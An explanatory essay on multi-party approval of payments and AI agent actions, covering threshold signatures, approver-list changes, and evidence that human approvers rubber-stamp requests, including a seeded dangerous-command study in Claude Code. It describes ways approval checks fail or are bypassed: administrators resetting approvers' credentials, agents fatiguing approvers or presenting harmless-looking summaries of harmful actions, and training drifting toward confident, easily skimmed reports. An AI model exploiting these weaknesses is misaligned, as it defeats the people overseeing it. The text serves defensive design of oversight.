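In February, AWS (2026) closed a route that let administrators of its sign-in service vote in an approver's name. They could do this by resetting the approver's credentials or changing where the service sent people to sign in. Approvers now have ten minutes and three attempts to enter a six-digit code from an email before their vote counts. An administrator who can also read company email might still be able to obtain the code, so a company should give the two jobs to different people.

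Bank examiners look for this problem. FDIC's *Wire Transfers* (2024), a checklist for examinations of US banks, covers whether the staff who set access rights are separate from those who enter payments and those who approve them. NCUA's *Wire Transfer Review Procedures*, written for examiners of US credit unions, includes a review of the log that records changes to a payment system's verification settings. The log can show that someone switched off the second approval for an afternoon, but only after the payments have been sent. The examiner also relies partly on the organisation under review, because the credit union supplies the screenshots of the log.

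### Accounts that check several signatures

Digital signatures let software check an approval without trusting the database that stores it. Each approver has a private key, which is a very large secret number, and a matching public key that anyone can see. The approver's device combines the private key with the details of a payment to produce a signature. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches those details, but nobody can feasibly forge one without the private key. Changing a digit of the account number makes the check fail, so the approval is valid only for the payment details that were signed.

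A multisignature account has a list of public keys and a rule such as 2-of-3. It releases money only with valid signatures from enough of those keys. NIST's *Threshold Schemes for Cryptographic Primitives* notes that signatures from separate keys can also enforce roles, for instance by requiring one from each of three groups in an organisation. The people checking the signatures can see who approved, which makes the approvers accountable.

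The protection depends on who checks the signatures. Bitcoin supports accounts that require more than one signature, and the computers that run its network check them. A company's own administrator cannot make those computers accept one signature instead of two. If the company checks the signatures on its own enforcement point, the administrator still cannot forge an approval, but might be able to replace the checking program or add a public key to the list of accepted keys.

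### One key divided into shares

If a company's bank accepts only one signature from one key, the company can divide that key among its approvers so that no one person can use it alone.

Brandão, Davidson and colleagues (2019), in *Time to Standardize Threshold Schemes for Cryptographic Primitives*, explain the idea with a secret number, 6, and five friends. Any three friends should be able to recover the number, but any two should learn nothing. The person who knows the secret picks a curve whose value at x = 0 is 6:

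p(x) = 6 + 9x + 8x², keeping only the remainder after division by 11

The five friends receive the values of the curve at x = 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, which are 1, 1, 6, 5 and 9. Three points are enough to determine this kind of curve, just as two points determine a straight line. If the first three friends call their numbers s₁, s₂ and s₃, they can recover the secret as follows:

3s₁ − 3s₂ + s₃ = 3 − 3 + 6 = 6

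The first two friends cannot do this alone. Their numbers cancel out, so they know only that the secret equals the third friend's number, which could be anything from 0 to 10.

Dividing a key this way protects it in storage, but the friends have to reassemble it to use it, and whoever does so could keep a copy. A threshold signature avoids this. Each approver uses a share to calculate part of the signature, and a program combines the parts without reassembling the key.

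NIST gives an example based on RSA, a widely used type of signature. An RSA signature raises a number representing the message to the power of the private key. Multiplying powers of the same number adds the exponents. Suppose the message is 2, the private key is 9, and three approvers hold the shares 2, 3 and 4. They calculate 2² = 4, 2³ = 8 and 2⁴ = 16, and the product is 512, which is the same as the full key's result, 2⁹. Real keys have hundreds of digits, and the real calculation keeps only remainders, which makes it infeasible to work out an approver's share from their result.

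This simple version needs all three approvers. Versions that accept any two of the three have shares that are more like the friends' numbers, and their final step is more complicated. Either way, the bank receives what looks like an ordinary signature and needs no new software. The bank also cannot tell which approvers took part, so the company needs its own record of them.

*The Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold (FROST) Protocol for Two-Round Schnorr Signatures* (Connolly, Komlo and colleagues) specifies a method developers can already use for another type of signature. NIST has not yet standardised threshold signatures. *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes* (Brandão and Peralta, 2026) invites researchers to submit designs for public analysis, and NIST scheduled 24 talks for September and October 2026 on planned submissions.

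Splitting a key does not automatically make it safer. Brandão and colleagues warn that a threshold scheme can give attackers more targets, because it adds devices and messages between them. If the company keeps all three shares in one cloud account, anyone who breaks into the account can sign alone. The person who divided the key may also have kept a copy. Some schemes prevent this by having the approvers' devices create the shares together, so the full key never exists in one place.

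The three methods differ in who could get round the count:

| | Workflow software | Multisignature account | Threshold signature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each approver has | A login | A complete key | A share of one key |
| Who counts approvals | The software | Whoever runs the account | Nobody, because too few shares cannot produce a signature |
| Who could get round the count | An administrator | Someone who controls the account's software or list of keys | Someone who obtains m shares or a copy of the full key |
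| Who can see which people approved | Anyone with access to the log | Anyone who checks the signatures | Nobody, from the signature alone |

A company can combine workflow software with a threshold signature. The invoice system might use the software to show each payment to the managers and collect their reasons, and the threshold signature to release the money. An administrator who tampered with the workflow could still show the managers false details, but could not release the money without the required signatures.

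### Changing the list of approvers

An administrator who can add two accomplices to the list of approvers can get a payment approved without forging anyone's vote. The list therefore needs at least as much protection as the payments.

On Amazon's system, the existing approvers must agree to any change in the team or its threshold. According to AWS's *Update an approval team*, they have 24 hours to approve a change proposed by the administrator, and any new members then have another 24 hours to accept their invitations. If any new member declines, the update fails and the existing team stays in place.

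If a 2-of-5 rule also covers changes to the list of approvers, two approvers working with the administrator could replace the other three. They could then misuse the company's money indefinitely, rather than only once as with a single payment. A company could require four of the five to agree to a new list, and notify all five before the change takes effect.

Changing the list of approvers for a multisignature account means replacing one public key with another wherever the account's rule is stored. With a threshold signature, the approvers can instead create new shares of the same key, even for a different number of people, and the bank does not have to change anything. NIST says that the holders should then discard the old shares. The old shares still work together, so if two former approvers under a 2-of-3 rule keep theirs, they can go on signing after they leave the company. If the company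 cannot be sure they deleted their shares, it should ask the bank to replace the key.

### Lost keys and absent approvers

An m-of-n rule can still work after some keys are lost. If one of five approvers loses a key under a 3-of-5 rule, the other four can still approve payments, but the chance of reaching three of them falls from 99.1% to 94.8%. After a second loss it falls to 73%, and after a third the remaining two cannot approve any payment. A company should therefore replace a lost key promptly, while enough approvers remain to authorise the replacement.

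A thief who steals one share under a 2-of-3 rule needs only one more. NIST describes how approvers can refresh all the shares, at regular intervals or after a breach. The stolen share can't be combined with the new ones, so the thief has to start again. Refreshing leaves the public key unchanged, whereas if each approver had a separate key, the company would have to replace the stolen key and tell everyone who relies on it.

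Approvers may also stop responding without anyone noticing. AWS classes an approver as inactive after two or more requests without a response, or if the person's login no longer works. AWS's *Multi-party approval now supports approval team baselining* (2026) announced that administrators can send test requests to see which approvers are reachable. These tests measure a, the availability in the formula, but not q, since a manager who approves everything would pass.

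If too few approvers remain, the team cannot approve replacements. AWS's *Troubleshooting* tells customers to contact AWS support with a new list of approvers and a statement of the business impact. AWS then reviews the case. Customers need some way to recover, but this process also bypasses the m-of-n rule. An attacker who convincingly posed as a locked-out customer might get a new list accepted without any votes from the old team.

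An administrator can make recovery necessary by deleting the sign-in service that the approvers use. No one can then vote, so protected operations stop. The deletion does not let the administrator approve anything, but a company should still treat an unexplained lockout as a possible attack.

Companies that use multisignature accounts or threshold signatures may have no support desk that can restore lost access. The company can keep a spare key or share in a safe outside the finance department, but this gives a thief one more to steal. Keeping the spare in a sealed container and recording who opens it would at least help show when someone has used it.

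### Delegation

When an approver is away, someone else must be able to act for them without using their password. The Government of Papua New Guinea's *Financial Management Manual Volume 2* (2026) requires a register of delegated authority. Each entry records the position, the type and limit of the authority, the funds it covers and how long it lasts. For bank account signatories, the register also includes the person's name and the account. Officials must review delegations at least once a year, and whenever a delegate changes position or an authority limit changes.

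A written register helps only if the payment system matches it. An invoice system could store the end date and limit with each delegation and reject votes outside them. Otherwise, a manager who covered for a colleague in August may still be able to approve payments in December. Under both the FDIC and NCUA procedures, examiners check that former employees no longer appear in the list of authorised users.

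Delegation can also reduce the number of people involved. Suppose two managers must approve a payment and one delegates to the other for a week. If the software only counts approvals, the remaining manager can give both. It should count different people instead, so that the absent manager has to delegate to someone who is not already approving the payment. Managers should also not be able to delegate to the invoice agent or to another AI system that the agent can instruct.

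### Waiting periods and urgent actions

A waiting period holds an action for a fixed time after enough people have approved it. In the band table, a payment above £80,000 to a new account waits for 24 hours. During that time, the third finance manager can read the request and object. The company can also write to the supplier at its old address, and a real supplier that has not changed its bank will reply quickly.

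Used this way, a time-limited veto adds to the required approvals instead of replacing them. If nobody objects during the wait, the payment goes out, but only if enough people have already approved it. The wait has to come before the company releases the money. The FDIC notes that payments through Fedwire, the US central bank's system for large transfers, are immediate, final and irrevocable.

Amazon's system currently has no such wait. Its only option is to run the operation automatically once enough people have approved it, so approvers may have no time to reconsider after the last approval.

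Waiting periods suit changes to the approver list particularly well, because a company can usually manage with its old approvers for another day. They do not suit urgent actions, which a second approval can also delay. A chemical plant, for example, should not need a second signature to close a leaking valve. NIST tells organisations to consider the risk of requiring two people when public or environmental safety depends on an immediate response.

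Another NIST control, AC-3(10), provides for an emergency override under conditions that the organisation defines in advance, with a record of each use. Fareham similarly gives staff extra powers to authorise spending once the council has set up a control centre for an emergency. An override is easy to add to workflow software by giving a director's account special powers. It is harder with a threshold signature, because a valid signature cannot be produced without the required number of signers. The company would have to arrange a separate emergency key with its bank and give it a low payment limit.

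### When two approvers are the same person

The calculation assumes that each approval comes from a different person, but software usually checks only that it comes from a different account. If one manager controls two of the three accounts in a 2-of-3 rule, that manager can approve payments alone, and the chance of a wrongful execution rises from 0.73% to 5%. The increase is smaller in a larger group. If one person controls two of the five accounts in a 3-of-5 rule, the chance rises from 0.12% to 0.73%.

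One person can end up with two logins without any dishonesty, for example if a manager changes jobs and keeps the old one. The FDIC's checklist has examiners confirm that nobody who can send payments has more than one set of credentials. NCUA tells its examiners to also verify that each user ID belongs to an individual employee. A shared account causes the opposite problem, since several people can cast the same vote and nobody can tell which of them did. NIST advises organisations to consider this lack of accountability before allowing shared accounts.

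Two people with separate accounts may still not make independent decisions. A second approver adds little protection if they approve whatthe finance director approves, or are afraid to refuse their own manager. Fareham's expense rules take account of rank. An employee's claim goes to someone above them, a director's claim goes to another director or a designated "super user", and the chief executive's claim goes to another senior officer with statutory duties. For the invoice agent, a company could require at least one approver who does not report to the person who ordered the goods.

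An agent gives one person another way to fill two roles. Suppose a finance manager tells the agent to pay an invoice from a company that the manager secretly owns. The agent enters the payment under its own account, and the manager approves it. The software records different identities for the maker and the checker, although one person made both decisions. Fareham forbids employees to authorise payments to themselves or to bodies in which they have a personal interest, but software cannot enforce this rule unless it has a record of the interest. It can still record who gave the agent each instruction and treat that person as the maker. The manager could not then approve the payment, and the request would go to someone else.

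## Why approvers come to accept requests without checking

Adding approvers protects a company only if each of them refuses a good share of harmful requests. In August 2026, Anthropic published an experiment on how people respond to permission prompts in Claude Code. Most people approved a dangerous command that they could have refused with one click.

### One dangerous command among routine ones

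Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a coding study for which the company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured.

Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage because only the displayed text had changed. The prompt was therefore a seeded test, a harmless fake request made to look harmful in order to measure whether approvers are checking.

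Only 143 testers refused, a detection rate of 13.6%. The automated reviewer that Claude Code uses in auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, which is enough to fill in the rest of the table:

| | Automated reviewer blocked | Automated reviewer allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
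| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Testers also did worse as sessions went on. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other prompts. The automated reviewer's rate stayed the same.

The experiment shows that people can miss an obvious danger, but the rate in ordinary work may differ from 13.6%. The testers had no code of their own to lose, which may have made them careless. But they knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful than usual, and real harmful requests are often less obvious than the ones in the study.

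The fall from 17% to 5% is also hard to interpret because Anthropic does not say how it chose when to show the dangerous prompt. If testers who clicked quickly were more likely to reach 50 prompts, some of the fall reflects which testers got that far.

Anthropic's comparison with the automated reviewer gives no figure for the harmless commands that either side refused, and a reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100%. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) agrees that asking people to click "OK" every few steps will not make them safe, but points out that the automated reviewer still missed 11% of the commands it should have blocked. Anthropic published the results to support a change to its own product, so an independent replication would be valuable.

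### Repetition

Habituation is the obvious explanation for the decline within a session. After approving dozens of harmless commands, a person starts responding to the familiar window instead of the words inside it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), a paper on approval for AI agents, cites earlier research in which people accepted standard-looking consent requests with little thought.

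Some people who use AI agents in software work say they have become less careful about permissions over time. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 such users and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions on permissions, 33.6% reported this change. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first, but kept seeing similar requests and "stopped caring".

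These are people's own accounts, and they may overstate how careful people are. In the same survey, 70.1% said they paid close attention to permission requests, but only 47.7% said they read them carefully, while 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved them by default.

Repetition cannot be the whole explanation. Even early in a session, about 83% of Anthropic's testers approved the dangerous command. Some may have brought the habit of approving from other software. But the participants in Yan's experiment did not work in software, and those who had to decide on all 18 actions still approved about 40% of the overreaching ones. So limiting the number of prompts would not be enough to make approvers check.

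### Rarity of harmful requests

People often miss things they seldom encounter, even when looking for them. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) tested it on radiologists who screen for breast cancer.

Over nine months, the researchers slipped 100 breast X-rays into the normal work of 14 radiologists at a hospital. Half of the X-rays showed cancer, but the researchers added them so slowly that cancers made up only about 1% of the radiologists' total cases. Nine months after this phase ended, six of the same radiologists read all 100 X-rays in a session of about three hours, so half the cases they saw were cancers.

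| | Cancer in about 1% of cases | Cancer in half of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed | 30% | 12% |
| Healthy cases flagged | 20% | 27% |

All six radiologists in the later session found the same seven of the 15 cancers that the practice had missed during normal work, so those seven were visible to a radiologist who expected to find cancer. The clinic and the laboratory also differed in other ways, but Evans and colleagues argue that radiologists should have been more motivated in the clinic, where they believed the patients were real.

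The two measures of judgement introduced earlier help explain the result. The radiologists' c, which measures how much evidence they wanted before raising an alarm, rose from about −0.28 when cancer was common to 0.16 when it was rare. Their d′, the ability to tell the two kinds of case apart, fell from about 1.8 to 1.4, but with only 50 cases of each kind this could be chance.

In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. They found that when targets were rare, people needed more evidence before reporting one, but their ability to recognise targets did not reliably change. Professionals and novices did not differ significantly. Smaller studies tended to report larger increases in the evidence needed, so selective publication may have exaggerated the average.

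The shift was larger when people learned after every decision whether they had been right. When targets are rare, this feedback mostly confirms that there was nothing to find. A finance manager may learn the same thing without explicit feedback, since 999 out of 1,000 approvals might be followed by no sign of trouble.

Wanting more evidence before concluding that a rare event has happened is often sensible, as the earlier invoice example showed. It becomes dangerous when missing a fraud does much more harm than delaying an honest payment, because the manager learns from experience how rare frauds are but not how much harm they do.

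Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) offer a different explanation in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*. They had 60 people search for a letter T among Ls and regularly asked whether they had been thinking about the task. The T appeared in either 10% or 50% of the searches. In most of the analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the difference in missed targets between the two rates. If this is right, many people miss rare targets because they have stopped paying attention, rather than because they are applying a stricter standard.

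Participants whose minds had wandered also took longer to decide that no T was present. A company therefore cannot assume that an approver who spends a minute on each request is checking it.

The effect can be severe at the levels of rarity approvers may face. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs studied searches for items that almost never appeared. Players looking for illegal items found 92% of those that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*.

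Most of this research concerns pictures, and reading a command is a different task. The results probably apply best to approvals that require spotting a small visual difference, such as one changed digit in an account number.

### Volume and unreadable requests

Checking also takes time, and an agent can produce requests faster than a person can read them. If a developer receives 200 requests in a session and spends 30 seconds on each, checking them takes an hour and 40 minutes. One interviewee in the study by Salerno and colleagues said there was no way to go through all the requests.

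People can avoid checking requests by setting the software not to ask. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission prompts switched off, and that 62% of users have used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which are typed instructions to the computer.

Some users also create standing permissions that are broader than they look. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule allowing some shell commands without a prompt. According to Anthropic, 5% allow any shell command, and another 43% allow any command that starts a programming language such as Python. A Python program can delete files or send data elsewhere, so the second rule gives the agent almost as much freedom as the first.

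Switching off prompts can be reasonable if the agent runs on an isolated machine with nothing valuable on it, and Anthropic does not say how many of these sessions ran on such machines. But it also leads to losses. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that user review was a factor in 105. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking. The paper attributes this to the hundreds of prompts per session that users would otherwise have had to answer. It counts only cases where something went wrong, so it cannot show how risky it is to switch prompts off.

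In 31 reports, the user saw a request but could not tell from it what would happen. For example, a prompt to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it runs whatever is in the file. To check properly, the user has to open the file and understand the code. A user who has tried this a few times and learned nothing useful has little reason to read the next prompt closely.

An attacker could deliberately increase the burden on approvers. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* refers to work in which Google DeepMind anticipates attacks designed to wear approvers down or to show them harmless-looking summaries of harmful actions.

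### Interruption of other work

An agent's request usually arrives while the approver is doing something else. To judge it, they have to remember what the agent was asked to do, find out what it has done since and work out what the next step would change. Approving is the quickest way to return to their own work, while refusing may mean explaining what the agent should do instead.

Mitchell and colleagues connect unchecked approval to two ways of thinking, one fast and habitual, the other slow and deliberate. Routine decisions encourage the fast kind, and people do not easily switch to the slow kind mid-task. The person using an agent also wants the work finished, but is supposed to look for reasons to stop it. One developer interviewed by Salerno and colleagues said that careful approval defeated the purpose of working faster, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something".

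Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval but only 3% of individual permission requests. The timing may help explain the difference, since a plan usually comes before the work starts, when the user is still thinking about the task. But people also reject plans because they would prefer a different design, so the 39% rate shows that users engage with plans but doesn't establish how well they find dangers in them.

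The evidence on interruption is weaker than the evidence on rarity. It comes mainly from interviews and from research on other kinds of work, and it does not show how much interruptions lower an approver's detection rate.

### Trust earned by a good record

Approvers also relax because the agent has done well. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 31.8% of respondents said they watched an agent less closely after it had performed reliably several times. Watching less closely is often a good use of their time, but they risk continuing to trust the agent when it is wrong.

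Researchers call excessive reliance on a machine's output automation bias. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on automated advice in hiring, quotes a definition that divides the resulting mistakes into omission errors, in which a person overlooks a problem because the machine did not point it out, and commission errors, in which a person follows a machine's wrong advice. A finance manager would make an omission error by missing a new account number that the agent's summary left out, and a commission error by accepting the agent's false statement that it had confirmed the number.

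People may give more weight to advice from a machine than to the same advice from another person. *Putting a human in the loop* reports an experiment in which participants made predictions using recommendations from an algorithm or a human. The two sources gave almost identical recommendations, and the researchers told participants that both sources were equally accurate. Participants still followed the algorithm's recommendations more closely.

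Another experiment shows how much damage this deference can do. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning, describes how Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 breast X-rays using suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, so that the radiologists would trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

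| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists were wrong more often than right when the AI's suggestion was incorrect. All the radiologists saw the ten correct suggestions first, so the experiment does not show how much of their trust came from seeing those and how much they would have given any AI product. The AI was also simulated, and it made mistakes far more often than a company would want from an agent that pays invoices.

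Approvers also seem to defer more when requests are hard to check. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people rely more on AI output as it becomes harder to verify independently. An approver may therefore trust an agent most on complicated requests, where its mistakes are hardest to find.

A good record is weak evidence about rare harm. If 0.1% of an agent's requests are harmful, the chance that its first 300 contain none is 0.999³⁰⁰, or about 74%. Most approvers of such an agent would therefore see a perfect record, which would barely help them distinguish a 0.1% rate from zero. The record is even weaker evidence if they did not check the requests, because some of the 300 may have caused harm that nobody has found.

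### Incentives that punish delay

An approver who delays a payment gets complaints from the supplier, the department that placed the order and perhaps their own manager, while a fraud they miss may never be discovered. Even if the company discovers the fraud, it may blame the agent, the bank or the supplier whose email was hacked, rather than the approver.

In the earlier calculation, a company whose manager detected 60% of frauds should review payments to new accounts above £825. Suppose the manager bears the full cost of every review and wrongful refusal but is blamed for only one missed fraud in ten. Checking is then worthwhile to the manager only above £8,250. Even if a written rule requires someone to check every payment above £825, the manager has little reason to do more than click "approve" on payments between those two amounts.

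Deadlines have a similar effect. A developer in the study by Salerno and colleagues described having three hours to deliver some work and deciding, "I'm not going to read anything". Another admitted that they often approved requests without much thought when rushed. Mitchell and colleagues also warn about approvers who benefit personally when the agent's work goes ahead, such as a developer whose employer measures how much code they produce.

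Better incentives might help approvers notice bad requests, but they may not fully offset the rarity of those requests. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports an experiment in which people found rare targets faster and more accurately when rewards differed between targets than when all targets earned the same. When reward and frequency favoured different targets, frequency had the stronger effect.

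### Why an approval rate proves little

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. It acknowledges that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, but argues that such a high rate suggests many users approve by reflex. The experiment is much stronger evidence of this than the approval rate, because a careful approver could have the same rate as someone who never catches anything.

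If p is the share of requests that are harmful, H the detection rate and F the share of harmless requests that the approver refuses, the approval rate is:

A = 1 − [p × H + (1 − p) × F]

Suppose that 0.1% of requests are harmful. One approver detects all of them and also refuses 2.9% of the harmless requests. Another detects none but refuses 3.0% of the harmless ones. For 100,000 requests, the results would be:

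| | Detects everything | Detects nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused, out of 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Harmless requests refused, out of 99,900 | 2,897 | 2,997 |
| All requests refused | 2,997 | 2,997 |
| Approval rate | 97.0% | 97.0% |

When harmful requests are this rare, going from catching none of them to catching all of them lowers the approval rate by only 0.1 percentage points. A slight change in how often the approver refuses harmless requests can hide that drop. To learn whether approvers are checking, a company needs to measure how they respond to requests it knows are harmful, as a seeded test does.

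Approving without checking also affects software that learns from past approvals. After a user has approved 40 similar commands, a program might stop asking about them. Salerno and colleagues warn that the user may have approved them because of tiredness or a deadline, so the program could create a permanent rule based on approvals given without proper checking.

Salerno and colleagues cite an earlier approval rate of 93% for Claude Code. If that figure is comparable to the later 97%, the increase could mean that users became less careful, that the agent made fewer bad requests, or both.

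### Habituation or justified trust

Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, tried to separate these explanations using public records of code review. They followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten code changes proposed by AI agents on GitHub, a website where developers share code. Together, these people completed 11,429 reviews over about seven months.

Yu and colleagues arranged the reviews by how much experience the reviewer had with agents' code at the time, and divided them into ten groups, or deciles. Between the first decile and the last, reviewers became more likely to approve and wrote less:

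| | First decile | Last decile |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews that approved the change | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Reviews that requested changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on the code, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Words of comment, per review | 18.6 | 13.5 |

The number of comments fell by 22%. Of the reviewers, 52% became more likely to approve, 28% became less likely and 20% stayed the same. Comparing the earlier half of each person's reviews with the later half gives a smaller rise in approvals, from 30.1% to 36.8%.

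Yu and colleagues consider habituation the best explanation because the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to have the largest drop in comments. They reason that reviewers who had rightly learned to trust the agents would approve more often but inspect the code just as thoroughly.

This argument is weaker than it looks, because the number of comments is an uncertain measure of attention. Reviewers usually comment on things they want changed, so even a careful reviewer would write less if the code improved. A reviewer can also read every line and leave no comment.

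In the study, the typical size of a proposed change stayed about the same, so the agents were not simply proposing smaller changes. Approval of code written by people fell in the same projects, from 37.8% in January 2025 to 29.1% in June, so reviewers had not become more lenient in general. But both findings also fit the explanation that agents' code had improved.

Yu and colleagues also found that a reviewer's experience predicted approval better than the date did. This counts against the explanation that the code steadily improved, since better code should have affected new and experienced reviewers alike. For any one reviewer, however, experience and time increase together, so their effects are hard to separate. Among people who had reviewed code from more than one agent, approval rose by similar amounts for three of the agents, but the companies behind the agents had all updated them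 during 2025.

The median time between an agent proposing a change and the reviewer answering also rose, from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. Proposals probably spent most of that time waiting for review, so the increase does not show whether reviewers read more or less carefully.

The study did not measure code quality, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that rising approval would be rational if the code had improved. The code could also have improved while reviewers caught a smaller share of its defects. Suppose that defects fell from 10% of proposed changes to 5%, while the share that reviewers missed rose from 40% to 80%. Missed defective changes would still make up 4% of all proposals, despite the better agent. To find out, researchers would need to know how many approved changes later turned out to be faulty.

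People who check fewer individual actions may also be supervising in another way. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cites measurements by Anthropic suggesting that experienced users let agents act without approval more often, but also interrupt them more often. Someone who watches the agent's work and intervenes when it goes wrong may be paying more attention than someone who approves every command. Intervening works only for mistakes that the user can notice in time and undo.

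### Losing the skill to judge

An approver who is alert, has enough time and wants to catch mistakes may still lack the skill to recognise them. Mitchell and colleagues argue that supervising AI agents can erode that skill.

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an irony of automation in 1983. The more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, and the less the operator knows about what is happening when the machine fails. The failures that remain are often unusual and require the most skill. For example, a finance manager who used to enter invoices would know which suppliers had changed banks before and whom to call about a strange request. After two years of approving an agent's entries, the manager may have forgotten much of this, and a successor who had never entered invoices would not have learned it.

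Mitchell and colleagues support the argument with research on long-term AI users, which has found signs of weaker critical thinking and less ability to spot abnormalities. They also point to experienced developers who rely too much on an agent when they work in an unfamiliar programming language. Some of the evidence is preliminary, such as a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model.

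People can also learn to make the same mistakes as a machine. In one experiment in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, participants classified images with help from an AI that made systematic errors. They kept making the same errors when they later worked without it. An approver who has learned an agent's mistakes might not notice them even when checking carefully.

Much of this evidence concerns people who let AI do their work, which is different from judging what an agent proposes to do. A manager who examines each payment properly gets plenty of practice at judging payments, even if they no longer enter any. The loss of skill may therefore come mainly from delegating the work and approving without thought, and less from supervision itself. Researchers would need long-term studies to tell, testing approvers' skill at the start and again at the end.

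Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt, as they learned to judge search results. They reply that a search engine gives people results to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that they have to authorise while following a plan with many steps. They add that agents are changing faster than people can adjust. These are reasons to doubt that people will adapt on their own, but they do not show that training would fail.

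The way developers train agents could also make the problem worse. If they treat each approval as a sign of good work, and tired users approve whatever sounds confident, training will favour confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim. Users would then have even less information to help them catch mistakes, and would approve more. Mitchell and colleagues present this cycle as a risk and do not show that it has happened. Developers could cause it unintentionally by using approvals to measure quality without checking whether anyone had read the requests.

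## How several approvers can make the same mistake

The m-of-n arithmetic assumes that approvers err independently, so that one person's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. But people who approve payments for the same company usually have similar training, use the same software and know what their colleagues have decided, so if one misjudges a request, the others may well misjudge it for the same reason. At Citibank in August 2020, three people approved a payment that accidentally sent out about $894 million.

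### Three approvals for the Revlon payment

Citibank administered a $1.8 billion loan to the cosmetics company Revlon, passing Revlon's payments on to the lenders. On 11 August, five lenders were exchanging their shares of the loan for shares of another one. Revlon had agreed to pay all the lenders the interest they had earned so far, about $7.8 million, but it was not repaying the principal.

Citibank's loan software, Flexcube, could not easily handle this combination. The law firm Cadwalader explains that the easiest method was to enter the transaction as if Revlon were repaying the whole loan. Flexcube would then pay interest to every lender, and staff would direct the principal to a "wash account", an internal account for entries that move no cash out of the bank. Flexcube sent every payment out of the bank unless someone overrode the default.

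Citibank required "six-eye" approval for such payments. A maker entered the details, a checker reviewed them, and an approver checked the work of both. The payment could not go out until all three had finished, so approval was an enforced precondition.

The trial judge, Furman (2021), found in *In re Citibank August 11, 2020 Wire Transfers* that the maker, the checker and the approver had all misunderstood the same screen. To keep the principal inside the bank, staff had to direct three fields, PRINCIPAL, FRONT and FUND, to the wash account. The bank's manual listed all three fields, but each of the three people believed that PRINCIPAL was enough. The resulting screen would have looked correct to anyone with that belief. Lowenstein Sandler's *Citibank’s $900 Million Black Swan* describes it as showing the PRINCIPAL line pointing to an internal account and the other two lines unselected.

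Flexcube then displayed a prompt to continue, with a warning that funds would leave the bank. The warning did not show the amount or whether the funds were interest, principal or both. The interest was meant to leave the bank, so the warning matched what the staff expected. They continued, and Citibank sent the lenders the entire principal from its own money.

Citibank discovered the mistake the next day and asked for the money back. Some lenders returned it, but others kept about $500 million, and Furman ruled that they could. An appeals court reversed that decision in September 2022 and required the lenders to return the money, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *No $500M Windfall for Lenders in Mistaken Wire Transfer Case* (2022).

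The three approvers were not necessarily careless. They may have looked closely and still approved the payment because they were wrong about what the screen's settings did. A fourth approver with the same belief would have approved it too. Someone who knew the manual might have stopped the payment. A warning that about $902 million was leaving the bank might also have stopped it, since the staff expected to send less than $8 million. But people can approve a mistake even when the total shown is correct, as the Citigroup trader did with a $196 billion basket.

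### The $81 trillion credit

In April 2024, Citigroup credited a customer's account with $81 trillion instead of $280. *Citi mistakenly credits $81 trillion to customer account*, a CBS News article based on Financial Times reporting, says a payments employee and a second worker both missed the error. A third employee noticed it an hour and a half after the bank processed the entry, and the bank reversed the entry several hours later.

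No money left Citigroup. The bank said that a payment of this size could not have gone out, and that its other controls would have stopped any funds from leaving. But those controls might not have caught a smaller mistake. *Citigroup's $81 trillion mistake is a warning* (Lake, 2025) reports that Citigroup had ten near misses of at least $1 billion in 2024 and 13 the year before. In a near miss, the bank processes the wrong amount but can recover the money.

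Unlike the error in the Revlon payment, this one took no special knowledge of the software to recognise. The sum was more than one and a half times the combined value of the companies in the S&P 500 share index. Anna Kooi, a consultant whom Lake interviewed, suggested that the cause might be poor training, badly set alerts or complacency, but she was commenting from outside the bank. Whatever the cause, a hard block on impossible amounts would have been more reliable than asking another person to check.

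### The arithmetic of dependent errors

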